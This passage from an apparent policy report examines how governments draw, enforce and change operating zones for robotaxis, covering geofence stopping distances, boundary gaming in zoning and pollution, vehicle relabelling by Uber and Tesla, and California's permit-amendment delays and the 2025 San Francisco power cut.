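Tesla set its own limits in Austin. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that the company kept human supervisors in the front seats for seven months before removing them from a few cars in January 2026. A cautious regulator would have proceeded in roughly the same order. But if a company is less cautious, a Texas locality can do little about it. Austin's school district, for example, could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off time.

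Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the vehicle and the service separately. The national government authorises a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances, and must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. California's test of "unreasonable risk" includes no such comparison. A taxi-like service can run under a separate permit that specifies its area, with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A British city can therefore refuse a robotaxi service, but it can't veto a self-driving car that somebody buys. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

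Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires approval of both the vehicle and each place where it will run. A federal agency approves the model nationally, but a vehicle may run only in a "defined operating area" that its keeper proposes and a state-designated authority finds suitable. The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely, whenever the vehicle is operating. In Nevada, the interim order required supervision, but the terms announced later did not include it.

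Under the 2022 regulations of Shenzhen, in southern China, fully autonomous cars with nobody at the wheel may run only in the areas and on the road sections that the city's traffic police designate.

| Place | Who draws the map | Who must consent | Can a locality refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | The company proposes and the state approves | The state, and an airport for its own land | Only at an airport |
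| Texas | The company | The state | No |
| Britain | National government for vehicles; the permit sets a service's area | National government and, for taxi-like services, the local licensing authority | Yes, for taxi-like services |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper proposes and the state's authority approves | A federal agency for the vehicle, the state's authority for the area | Depends on the state |
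| Shenzhen | The city's traffic police | The city | Yes, the city decides |

Nevada bars Clark County from requiring a permit from a robotaxi company or imposing rules on it that don't apply to other drivers, but the county's aviation department can keep the same company out of Harry Reid airport. This may be because an airport acts partly as a landowner. The difference is odd, since residents of a crowded street have just as much interest in where cars stop but no landowner to represent them.

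A local veto can block trips that cross boundaries. A British service that crosses three licensing areas needs three consents, so the most reluctant authority decides whether passengers can make the whole trip. A drafter could give localities control over stopping places and school streets, where they know more than the state, and leave through traffic to the state.

### What small and broad zones cost

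Small zones serve few trips because a trip must start and end inside the zone. If a zone contains 10 per cent of the places people travel to and from, and people travel at random, it can serve only 1 per cent of trips. Doubling its share to 20 per cent raises that to 4 per cent. Real trips cluster, and a visitor can go from a hotel to a show without leaving the Strip, so ten cars there would have been more useful than if people travelled at random. They still would not have helped most residents get to work. The ban on airport pick-ups also made the service less useful in a city that, according to Fortune, had 38.5 million visitors in 2025.

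Operators bear fixed costs, such as a depot, mapping and remote staff, so a company may decline to open at all if it cannot see how the zone will grow. But a generous cap does little for an operator without enough cars to fill it. In August, Zoox was running about 50 of its permitted 100 cars, and Tesla's cap of 5,000 was about 250 times the number of driverless cars it had on the road nationwide. A cap of 100 would hardly have restricted Tesla in the first months, and the Authority could have decided again before the fleet grew.

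A small zone also limits what the regulator can learn. Ten cars on the Strip would have encountered dense crowds, heavy taxi traffic and long nights, but no freeways and probably few school buses. Waymo's faults with closed freeway work zones and stopped school buses would not have shown up there, and a clean record would have been little evidence of how the cars would drive in a suburb at 8 a.m.

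Broad permission reveals faults sooner, but the public bears the risk. Waymo's failures with school buses appeared on ordinary streets in Austin, with children nearby. Texas had no smaller first stage of permission, though one would have revealed these failures only if it had included school routes.

A regulator could start with a small fleet on varied streets. It would learn more from a hundred cars spread over a business district, a suburb and a stretch of freeway than from a hundred on one boulevard, with the same total miles at risk. The advantages of one compact area are mostly practical. The city can train the firefighters of a single district, put staff at the few junctions where cars get stuck, and hear from the same residents every week. The compact area is probably better if the main worry is blocked streets, and varied streets are probably better if it is a rare driving error.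 On varied streets, the cars should carry a person wherever the regulator is most worried.

The interim order required Tesla to seek new approval for an eleventh car. As reported, it contained no mileage, incident count or date that would have qualified Tesla for that approval. A drafter who sets a cap of ten cars should specify the evidence needed to raise it in the same document, so that the company knows what to collect and the regulator has a standard to judge it by.

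## Drawing the boundary and detecting attempts to game it

Nevada's interim order kept Tesla's ten cars inside an approved map of the Las Vegas Strip. The boundary works only if each car's software can detect how close the edge is and act before the car crosses it. Even then, companies can obey the boundary and still defeat its purpose.

### How software stores an edge

*PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025), a paper on keeping ground vehicles inside a geofence, describes three common ways to store the geofence's boundary. A polygon is a list of corner points joined by straight lines. A corridor is the space between two boundaries, which suits a truck route. A distance function gives every point on the map its distance to the nearest edge, as a positive number inside the permitted area and a negative number outside.

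A polygon is the easiest boundary to put in a permit because anyone can plot its corners. Checking only whether the car is inside the polygon gives no warning before the car crosses the boundary, so the software can use the car's distance to the boundary to decide when to brake. The permit only needs to list the corners because the software can calculate the distance from them.

The permit should also name the coordinate system. Xu's (2018) thesis on drones, *EU H2020 GAUSS Project. Geo-Fencing Software System*, explains that satellite positioning and British maps use different ones. Height is more troublesome because a satellite receiver measures it from an idealised model of the earth's surface, while building records usually give height above the ground. A ceiling of 150 feet is therefore ambiguous unless the rule states where to measure from.

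Yu and Scheidegger also classify geofences by how they work. A static fence has a fixed location, and a dynamic one appears or moves, for example around roadworks. A vehicle must never cross a hard fence, while a soft fence has a buffer in which the vehicle responds gradually, perhaps by slowing down. A passive fence only warns the driver, but an active one brakes or steers. California requires that a robotaxi be unable to drive itself outside its approved area, which amounts to a hard, active and mostly static fence. The school zone in Auburn, Washington, where flashing beacons keep delivery robots out, is dynamic.

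An outside service can send a vehicle a new boundary or a request to stop, but in Yu and Scheidegger's scheme only a controller on board may operate the brakes and steering. A city that wants to close a street therefore depends on the company's software to carry out its request.

### How far from the edge a vehicle has to act

An edge that the car knows in advance costs little, because the car can plan to turn off before it gets there. The harder case is an edge that appears while the car is moving towards it. The distance the car needs is

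s = e + vt + v²/(2a)

where e is the error in its estimated position, v its speed, t the delay between the city's order and the brakes, and a the rate at which it slows. Take an error of 1 metre, a delay of 1 second and braking at 3 m/s². At 25 mph, which is 11.2 metres per second, the sum is 1 + 11.2 + 20.8, or 33 metres.

| Speed | Travel during the delay | Braking | Total with 1 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
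| 3 mph (delivery robot) | 1.3 m | 0.3 m | 3 m |
| 15 mph | 6.7 m | 7.5 m | 15 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 20.8 m | 33 m |
| 45 mph | 20.1 m | 67.4 m | 89 m |
| 65 mph | 29.1 m | 140.7 m | 171 m |

Small zones are mostly buffer. If a city wants no moving car within 50 metres of a fire, cars doing 25 mph must receive the order to stop when they are 83 metres away. A circle of that radius has 2.8 times the area of the protected circle. At 45 mph, the distance is 139 metres and the area is 7.7 times the protected area.

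Braking twice as hard would cut the stopping distances to 23 metres at 25 mph and 55 metres at 45 mph, with more risk to the passengers and to whoever is following. The delay before the order reaches the car can matter much more. If it is ten seconds instead of one, a car at 25 mph needs 134 metres. A drafter who wants small temporary zones should limit that delay or slow the traffic nearby. With a one-second delay, cars approaching at 15 mph need only 15 metres.

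When the edge appears, some cars will be too close to stop before it, however well they are driven. The rule can excuse any car that was within its stopping distance at the time and braked at once, which the operator's log would show. It should also state what the car does next, because a car that stops in the lane just outside a fire cordon is in the way of the fire engine. Yu and Scheidegger prefer braking where there is little room to the side and steering where there is enough, so a sensible rule would be to take the last turning before the cordon, or to stop if there isn't one.

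Position error matters most where an edge runs along a street. If the line follows the middle of the road, a 1-metre error can make a car appear to be on the wrong side of it. A drafter can avoid many arguments by running edges across streets or behind buildings.

### Violations and gaming leave different traces

A vehicle may breach a geofence because its driver is inattentive, its map is out of date, its position estimate has drifted or somebody has fed it false satellite signals. In each case the vehicle crosses the line, and a log or camera can record it. Boundary gaming leaves no such record because everyone involved follows the letter of the rule. However, it tends to cause crowding, with many more buildings, vehicles or stops just inside a limit than ordinary need would put there.

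Operating close to a limit doesn't prove bad faith. A driver who does 29 mph in a 30 mph zone is complying, and any numerical limit gives people a reason to use the whole allowance. To call something gaming, one has to know what the rule was for and show that the harm it was meant to prevent happened anyway. Gaming in this sense is usually lawful, whereas evasion breaks the rule.

### Reshaping the lot and the building

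New York limits how much an owner may build based on the size of the "zoning lot", which can combine several properties. All the land in the zoning lot counts towards the limit, including land the new building doesn't cover. At 200 Amsterdam Avenue, on Manhattan's Upper West Side, a developer planned a 55-storey tower on a zoning lot of 110,794 square feet. The lot had 39 sides, according to the Supreme Court, New York County, in *Committee for Envtl. Sound Dev. v Amsterdam Ave. Redevelopment Assoc. LLC* (2019), because it included parts of four neighbouring tax lots, the parcels on the city's tax map.

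Two civic groups argued that a zoning lot had to consist of whole tax lots. The zoning text requires the land to be either "unsubdivided" or made up of at least two "lots of record", but it defines neither term. In February 2020 a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, ordered the developer to take down the floors that exceeded the limit.

A year later, the Appellate Division, First Department reversed this in *Committee for Environmentally Sound Development v Amsterdam Avenue Redevelopment Associates LLC* (2021). It held that the text was ambiguous and the city's appeals board had read it rationally, so the trial judge should have deferred to the board. The court also considered the case moot, because the tower had grown from 22 floors when the trial judge first ruled against the permit in March 2019 to 53 by that September, and the opponents had not sought an injunction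 at every stage. The state's highest court declined to hear the case on 9 September 2021, according to Kramer Levin, a law firm that acted for the developer.

The developer had a good answer to the charge of gaming. The city's buildings department had let zoning lots include parts of tax lots since a 1978 memo, and the developer listed 34 other approved lots that did so. The 39-sided lot also predated the project, since the department had approved it in June 2015, four months before the developer bought the site. The Municipal Art Society's *Appellate Divison Decision in 200 Amsterdam is Absurd and Unreasonable* (2021) still called the lot "gerrymandered" and said the court had given developers carte blanche. In law, though, the developer had relied on an official reading of the rule when planning the project.

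The NYC Buildings Department's one-page *Buildings Bulletin 2020-003* (2020) fixed the problem by barring new zoning lots from containing parts of tax lots. It exempts any lot for which the department had already issued a permit.

Developers also added empty height to New York towers. The city limits floor area but does not count floors of mechanical equipment. Until 2019 it set no limit on how tall those floors could be, so a developer could put a very tall one low in the building to give the flats above it a better view.

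At 36 West 66th Street, near Lincoln Center, the developer first proposed a 27-storey building 292 feet tall. After merging land in two zoning districts, it planned a 39-storey tower 775 feet tall, with four mechanical floors taking up 198 feet of the height. The zoning rules required at least 60 per cent of the permitted floor area, or 329,125.8 square feet, to be below 150 feet. The design had 329,131.92 square feet below that height, about 6 more than required.

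A trial judge annulled the approval as contrary to the rule's purpose, which was to limit height. The Appellate Division, First Department reversed that decision in *City Club of N.Y. v New York City Bd. of Stds. & Appeals* (2021), noting that the rule restricted height only indirectly and set no maximum in feet. A separate challenge to the mechanical floors failed in the same court's *Landmark West! Inc. v New York City Bd. of Stds. & Appeals* (2022), because the rules in force when the foundations were finished gave no ground for objecting to them. Drafters therefore cannot count on a court to enforce a purpose that is missing from a rule's numerical limits.

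City planners found the pattern by reviewing ten years of construction (New York City Planning Commission, 2019). They found no excessive mechanical floors among more than 700 buildings in districts with tighter height controls. They also looked at more than 80 buildings in tower districts. Most had mechanical floors between 10 and about 25 feet high, but seven had mechanical spaces totalling roughly 80 to 190 feet. In the districts with a rule about floor area below 150 feet, these spaces often began just above that height.

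The city's fix counts a mechanical floor below the flats as floor area if it is taller than 25 feet. In the commission's example, a space 132 feet tall counts as five floors because 132 ÷ 25 is about 5.3. Mechanical floors within 75 feet of each other count together, so a developer can't avoid the rule by putting a flat between two of them. The city council adopted the rule on 29 May 2019, according to Kramer Levin.

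Under this limit, a developer could still keep nearly a quarter of a tower's height out of the count by spacing 25-foot mechanical floors just over 75 feet apart. Community boards asked for a limit of 12 to 15 feet. Engineers replied that efficient heating equipment, water tanks and ducts sometimes need more than 25 feet, and most of those the commission asked suggested 30 to 35. A limit strict enough to stop every abuse would therefore have made some legitimate buildings worse. The NYC Department of City Planning later proposed 35 feet for central business districts.

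Of the three ways to write a place-dependent rule, a performance standard is the easiest to game, because it needs a number and a unit to calculate it over. For vehicles, the unit might be one stop. Suppose a city limits stops in a bus lane to 120 seconds, and its cameras record 40 stops lasting 110 to 120 seconds and 10 lasting 120 to 130. If the limit had no effect, the two groups should be about the same size, and chance would put at least 40 of the 50 stops under the limit only about once in 84,000 times. Short stops are more common than long ones, which could explain part of the difference, so the city should also check a street without the limit.

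That result might only show that cars leave on time, which is what the city wanted. It would be gaming if the cars moved forward a few metres and stopped again. The city could then count all of a car's stops on one block as one stop, much as New York adds up neighbouring mechanical floors, or remove the threshold by charging by the second.

There is very little evidence that robotaxi companies game the boundaries of their operating domains. They have the opportunity in California, where each company drafts its own domain. But a company that leaves out a difficult junction is doing what its permit requires.

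### Moving to the other side of the line

Pollution studies have the best statistics on moving to exploit a boundary, because smoke crosses borders and the authority on the other side can't regulate its source. Morehouse and Rubin (2021), in *Do polluters use borders and wind to strategically locate?*, tested for this among American power plants. Of the coal-fired generating units operating in 2018, 57 per cent stood within 5 kilometres of a county border. That alone is weak evidence of strategic siting, because coal plants need water and rivers often form borders.

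The two economists compared the part of each plant's county that lay downwind with the part upwind. Having less land downwind doesn't improve a plant's access to fuel or water, so if nobody took the wind into account, the downwind part should be the smaller one for half of all plants. The economists used gas plants as a check, since they pollute much less and their owners have less reason to consider the wind when choosing a site.

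| Where the downwind area is the smaller one | 515 coal plants | 1,258 gas plants | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the plant's county | 57.7% | 48.6% | 50% |
| In its state | 54.2% | 45.7% | 50% |
| In both | 35.3% | 24.6% | 25% |

The county figure for coal would come up by chance about three times in 10,000. It is roughly 40 more plants, out of 515, than an even split would give. The effect is therefore real but moderate, and we can't tell from it which 40 plants are involved. *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026), the published version, reaches the same conclusion and estimates that 99 per cent of coal plants' emissions leave their home county within six hours.

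*How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) compared the locations of 16,211 major air polluters with those of 20,536 producers of hazardous solid waste, which need similar sites but whose waste does not blow away. The odds that a facility was an air polluter rather than a hazardous waste producer were 22.4 per cent lower at the point farthest from a state's downwind border than at the border itself.

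Neither study proves evasion. Monogan and colleagues could not tell whether firms chose these sites or states steered firms towards them. Morehouse and Rubin found that about 58 per cent of coal plants had the smaller area downwind both before and after the Clean Air Act of 1963, so the federal air-quality rules that grew out of that act cannot explain where the older plants were built. Their builders may have wanted fewer local complaints.

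Coal plants cannot move, but they can still adjust their emissions to the location of monitors. *Go with the Wind* (Sun, 2025) found that coal plants emitted 0.8 per cent more sulphur dioxide when the wind was one standard deviation more favourable, meaning that it blew their smoke away from the official monitors. The effect is small, but it is a warning to a city that would measure robotaxi noise or speed with a few fixed devices whose positions everyone knows.

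Congress and federal regulators have tried to fix the border problem by holding the source responsible for harm across the border. The Clean Air Act forbids emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet air standards, and a 2011 rule gave 27 states emissions budgets linked to downwind states. New York and several other states were still suing over upwind ozone in 2019.

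Use-based zoning is the easiest kind to avoid by relocating, because it depends only on which district an activity is in. Relocating is often what the rule intends, and a factory that moves from a residential street to an industrial district has done what the village of Euclid wanted. Relocating becomes gaming when the harm still reaches the people the boundary was meant to protect.

*Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (Auto Rental News, 2016) reported that Uber moved its self-driving test cars from San Francisco to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations. The move was open and lawful, and it shifted all of the risk from Californians to people in Arizona. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe with a safety driver at the wheel.

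Evidence on robotaxis within a city is even thinner, and there seems to be no published test like Morehouse and Rubin's, though one would be easy to run. If a regulator bans pick-ups within a quarter-mile of a site, as Nevada did for Tesla around the Las Vegas airport, it can count pick-ups by distance from the site and look for a ring of them just outside the limit. It should then compare this with the pattern around a similar site that has no ban, because the hotels and car parks near airports generate pick-ups anyway. If the ban is causing the ring and the streets there are blocked, a wider ban may only push the ring outwards. A marked pick-up area with enough room would probably help more.

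### Relabelling the vehicle

Uber's dispute with California was about a definition. The company began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without the state's testing permit. The permit cost $150 and required proof of insurance, and 20 companies had one, according to IT Pro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016). Permit holders also had to report every crash and every time a driver had to take over, and those reports became public.

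Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous vehicles under the state's definition because they needed an operator in the driver's seat, KQED reported. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, compared them with Teslas, whose drivers also had to be ready to take control, according to DW. The Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to apply for a permit. Uber refused on the 16th, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). Five days later the department revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber stopped operating them.

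This case comes closest to evasion of all those here, because Uber kept driving after the regulator told it that it was breaking the rule. No court ruled on the definition, though, and Uber's reading had some merit, since a car that needs constant watching resembles one with driver assistance. But SAE International's levels depend on what the maker designs a system to do. Uber was testing cars meant to operate without a driver, and a person was in the seat because the design was unfinished.

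Tesla makes nearly the same argument for its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, and regulators have accepted it. The service runs under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine companies use. The Los Angeles Times (2025) explained that this permit alone does not allow rides in autonomous vehicles, even with a person behind the wheel. So the service is lawful only if its cars do not count as autonomous.

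In July 2025 Tesla told the CPUC, California's regulator of passenger services, that it would open its rides to employees' friends and family and to selected members of the public, in an area from Sausalito and Berkeley down to Los Gatos. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* quotes the regulators as responding that Tesla may do this in a non-autonomous vehicle with a driver. Tesla has also held a permit since 2014 to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver.

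Waymo and Zoox must send the commission quarterly data, which it publishes. Electrek (2026) reports that a senior commission official confirmed in March 2026 that Tesla is "not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements", and calls Tesla's "Robotaxi" service a regulatory blind spot. The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms* reports that Tesla had acknowledged in a February filing that the service relied on drivers in the cars.

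Many carmakers sell Level 2 systems, and any taxi or ride-hailing driver in California may use one without a permit. Tesla told the commission that extending the reporting rules to these systems would be burdensome and that its technology could make driving safer. As the regulators interpret the rules, Tesla has complied. Critics can still fairly object that passengers book a "Robotaxi" but the public gets none of the data it would expect from that name.

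An operating-domain permit is the most exposed to relabelling, because its limits apply only to systems that need a permit. When a use-based code lists what it permits, an owner who avoids one label still has to find another that the district allows, as DoorDash did with "laboratory". In California, a car that avoids the label "autonomous" can drive wherever an ordinary car can.

Relabelling is also the hardest kind of gaming to detect, because a company that leaves the regulated class stops reporting. An odd-shaped lot, by contrast, is on file at the land registry, and a power plant is visible from the road. To judge whether Tesla's label fits, the commission would want to know what share of passenger miles the software drives and how often the driver takes over, but it collects those figures only from companies that have already accepted that they belong in the regulated class.

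California has fixed part of this problem. Under its April 2026 rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles does not have to rely on a company's own description when it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous, but the California Public Utilities Commission's reporting requirement still depends on the classification.

A drafter could instead base the duty to report on what happens during the trip. Any company that carries paying passengers in its own cars while software steers and brakes could have to report crashes, miles under software control and takeovers, whatever level of automation it claims. That would cover Tesla's service but not private owners driving to work. The rule could at first leave out ride-hailing drivers who use lane-keeping in their own cars, because Uber or Lyft would have to collect the data from dozens of makes of car that they neither own nor control.

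## Changing the zone and what it costs

A zone's rules have to change to fix a gamed boundary, open another suburb to robotaxis, or keep them away from a burning building. In California, a company that wants to widen its zone waits months. The state can narrow the zone at once if it sees an imminent hazard, and an emergency official can close part of it with a message that the company must act on within two minutes.

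### What a company must do to widen its zone

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to apply for an amended permit before it changes the level of automation, adds a type of road, raises its cars' maximum speed by more than 15 mph, enters a new area, removes a condition such as fog from its list of those its cars can't operate in, adds a make or model, or changes its days or hours of operation.

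Each time a manufacturer changes its operating domain in California, it pays the $3,275 fee again, updates its safety case and notifies the local authorities. Light-duty vehicles must also cover 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain, with or without a driver. That is half the minimum for each stage of testing before a first permit. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles. Heavy trucks need 250,000, of which up to 200,000 may be outside California.

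Driving the miles costs more than the fee. At an average of 15 mph, 25,000 miles take about 1,670 hours, which comes to about $67,000 in wages if the person in the driver's seat earns $40 an hour. That is still a small expense for a company with a large fleet. The miles are also weak evidence of safety, because a clean record over that distance rules out only incident rates above 120 per million miles.

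A company must drive the same 25,000 test miles to add one street as to add 12 counties, so it has a reason to combine many changes into one request. Waymo's last amendment covered large parts of northern and southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. A city that prefers gradual growth would want the required testing to increase with the size of the change. The rule could, for example, require five test passes over every new mile of road. Adding 40 miles of streets would then take 200 test miles, and adding 5,000 would take 25,000. The testing would also take place on the new roads, where the hazards are new.

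Two of the triggers for an application are poorly matched to the harm. A company whose cars are allowed to drive at 25 mph can raise that to 40 mph without applying, as long as it adds no new type of road, even though the cars would have 2.56 times the kinetic energy. But "modify" the hours, read literally, includes shortening them, so the company would have to apply before stopping an hour earlier at night.

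Waymo's approved domain already includes every speed limit, every hour and nearly every kind of weather and road, so most of the triggers are unlikely to arise for it again, apart from a new area or a new vehicle. A broad first approval also covers most later changes.

### How long Waymo waited

To charge for driverless rides in a new area, Waymo also needs the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve its passenger safety plan. The dates below come from the CPUC's August 2026 approval letter, except the date of the DMV's first approval, which comes from the CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024).

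| New area | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from filing | Days from DMV approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 9 Nov 2022 | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 | 274 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 | 50 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | 63 |
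| More of northern and southern California, and the Ojai | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 | 266 |

The first approval needed a vote of the commissioners, while staff decided the other three. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024) explains that staff "need only determine as a technical matter" whether an expansion fits what the commission has already authorised, so their review is close to by-right approval.

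The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* gives two more cases, both from Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise waited 209 days for its first approval and 237 for an expansion, and the commissioners voted on both. Across all six cases, the three decided by a vote took between 209 and 241 days, and the three decided by staff took 42, 54 and 198. This is a small sample, and first applications raise harder questions than expansions. Cruise's expansion is the most useful comparison because it took as long as a first application, though the commissioners decided it on the same day as Waymo's first application.

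Staff lengthened the 2022 review slightly by moving the protest deadline from 2 to 30 January 2023, first because of the holidays and then at the request of San Francisco's transport agencies, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). But opposition explains little of the variation in review times. The 2024 filing drew five protests and took 42 days, while the next one took 54 days even though the CPUC (2025) recorded no protests against it.

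The 2026 review was slow even though staff handled it. Insurance Journal reported that if staff do not approve a filing within 30 days, it is suspended for up to 120 more days, which the agency can extend by another 180. Suspension only extends the review, and the company's existing service continues. Staff first suspended the 2026 filing until 27 June. They later extended the suspension to 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026), and approved the filing six weeks before the new deadline.

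Of the 198 days, staff took 93 to ask Waymo for more information, and Waymo took 14 to answer. Staff then took another 91, although the second protest period ended on 28 May without a protest. Their approval letter describes what they asked but does not explain either of the long gaps.

Waymo caused some of the delay too. It filed 68 days after the DMV's approval, compared with eight days in 2024 and nine in 2025. It took 33 days in 2022, but that year it had to show that a representative car had run on California roads for 30 days after the DMV permit. That requirement did not apply to the expansions, so the 68 days, about a quarter of the 266, were Waymo's own time.

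The 2024 approval came quickly, but the dispute over it lasted for months. Four of the five protesters asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision. The commissioners upheld it on 20 June 2024 and on 17 October refused Los Angeles's request for a rehearing, 272 days after Waymo had filed. That is about as long as the wait in 2026, but the 2024 approval stayed in force during the dispute, so Waymo could charge for rides from day 42.

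### What the wait protects

Waymo could already drive on the new streets during the 266 days, but it had little reason to send many cars because it could not charge for rides.

The wait also let staff ask about a power cut that left Waymo cars stuck across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after the DMV's decision. In May, staff asked how the company protects riders and the public in such events. Waymo had to describe its incident teams and its messages to riders before it could expand.

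The delay left would-be riders without the service. Organisations for blind people, who cannot drive themselves, were among the expansion's supporters. But the loss was smaller than 266 days of full service, because Waymo would not have been ready to provide that for the whole period. Waymo said its rollout would be gradual, and Electrek noted that depots, charging, mapping and remote staff had to come first.

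Waiting is worthwhile while somebody is learning something from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that opening a new area is worth $100,000 a day to riders and the company together. There is an even chance that the cars have a hidden fault that would cause $20 million of harm there before anyone stopped them. Cars running in other cities would reveal such a fault after 60 days on average. The expected harm prevented by waiting D days is then

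$10 million × (1 − e^(−D/60))

and the cost is $100,000 × D.

| Days of waiting | Expected harm prevented | Value of service lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3.9 million | $3.0 million | +$0.9 million |
| 60 | $6.3 million | $6.0 million | +$0.3 million |
| 90 | $7.8 million | $9.0 million | −$1.2 million |
| 198 | $9.6 million | $19.8 million | −$10.2 million |

The best wait is about 31 days, because most of the learning comes early while the cost of waiting grows at a constant rate. If the fault would cause $200 million of harm, the best wait is 169 days, so long reviews can make sense for rare disasters. If the regulator could stop the cars quickly enough to limit the harm to $10 million, the best wait would be zero, so a regulator that can narrow a zone quickly can reasonably widen it sooner. The formula assumes that the regulator hears about the fault and acts on it, which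 depends on good reporting from the other cities.

### Narrowing the zone

The April 2026 rules let the California DMV restrict a permit without suspending it. The department can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the operating domain, shorten the hours or require a test driver or support worker in each car. It must ordinarily give 30 days' written notice, but a restriction can take effect immediately if the hazard is imminent. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile.

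To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. Once satisfied, the department must lift it, and the company does not have to pay the amendment fee or drive 25,000 miles. A regulator should find this easier to use than suspension, which stops an entire service even if the fault affects only one junction. If Waymo's trouble with school buses had arisen in California under these rules, the department could have closed residential streets to the company's cars between 7 and 9 a.m. and left the rest of the service running.

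The clause on immediate restrictions has a drafting flaw. It refers to a hazard from autonomous vehicle "testing", although it belongs to the rules for commercial service, so a company could argue that it does not apply to paid rides. The department could answer with a later clause, which allows immediate restrictions when deployment poses an imminent hazard.

Police notices of noncompliance can supply evidence for a restriction. The officer records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's licence plate, and confirms that the automated system was engaged. The manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The provision sets no fine, but the recorded locations are useful because thirty notices from one junction are a good reason to restrict that junction.

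Notices are uneven evidence, though, because officers write more of them where they patrol more. The department would want to divide the notices in each district by the miles driven there. Companies must report each vehicle's miles every quarter, but the rules do not require a breakdown by street or district. Adding one would take little work, since the cars already record where they go.

The department can also demand information from the company after a credible report from another agency, the public or a public platform, which presumably includes a video posted online. One resident's report can therefore start an inquiry, but cannot by itself lead to a restriction. If the company does not answer, the department may suspend its permit.

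Companies narrow their own zones faster than any regulator does. Waymo stopped freeway driving while it worked on a problem its cars had with construction zones, and needed no one's permission to resume. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* called this "a temporary ban on highway operations", which could suggest that a regulator ordered it. A public list of restrictions should record who imposed each one, because a company can lift its own at any time.

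### Two minutes to send an order

Since 1 July 2026, a local emergency official in California has been able to send a company an electronic message that marks out an area its cars must leave or avoid. The company must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving it. The official decides how long the closure lasts and may extend it. A company whose cars break the closure can face a restriction or suspension, according to the California DMV.

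The provision allows two minutes for sending the order and sets no deadline for clearing the area. The department's announcement is easy to misread because it puts "within two minutes" straight after the words about leaving the area. A fire captain reading it quickly might expect the street to be empty after two minutes.

With a delay of 120 seconds, the stopping formula from the previous section shows that a car doing 25 mph has to be at least 1,366 metres from the boundary when the official sends the message to be sure of stopping outside it. Cars already inside need more time. A car averaging 10 mph needs at least three minutes to drive out from the centre of a circle with a half-mile radius, so it might leave about five minutes after the message. If it has three miles to drive, it leaves after about 20 minutes.

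An official cannot start using the system in the middle of a fire, because once the official gives notice, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide what is needed to connect. A city that has not done this in advance must rely on phone calls. The requirement covers only vehicles rated under 10,001 pounds, so it does not apply to the heavy driverless trucks that the same rules allow on California's roads.

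### The San Francisco power cut

San Francisco had no such system on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave its account to the CPUC the following month.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above the usual volume and the answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

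The sudden change is typical of a queue, and it means a system can work well for five hours and then fail within the next hour. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour. At 550 requests an hour, few cars wait long. At 800, the backlog grows by 200 an hour, so a car that sends a request after 55 minutes joins a queue of about 183 and waits about 18 minutes.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, at least 53 hours in total. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo warned that the count also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights.

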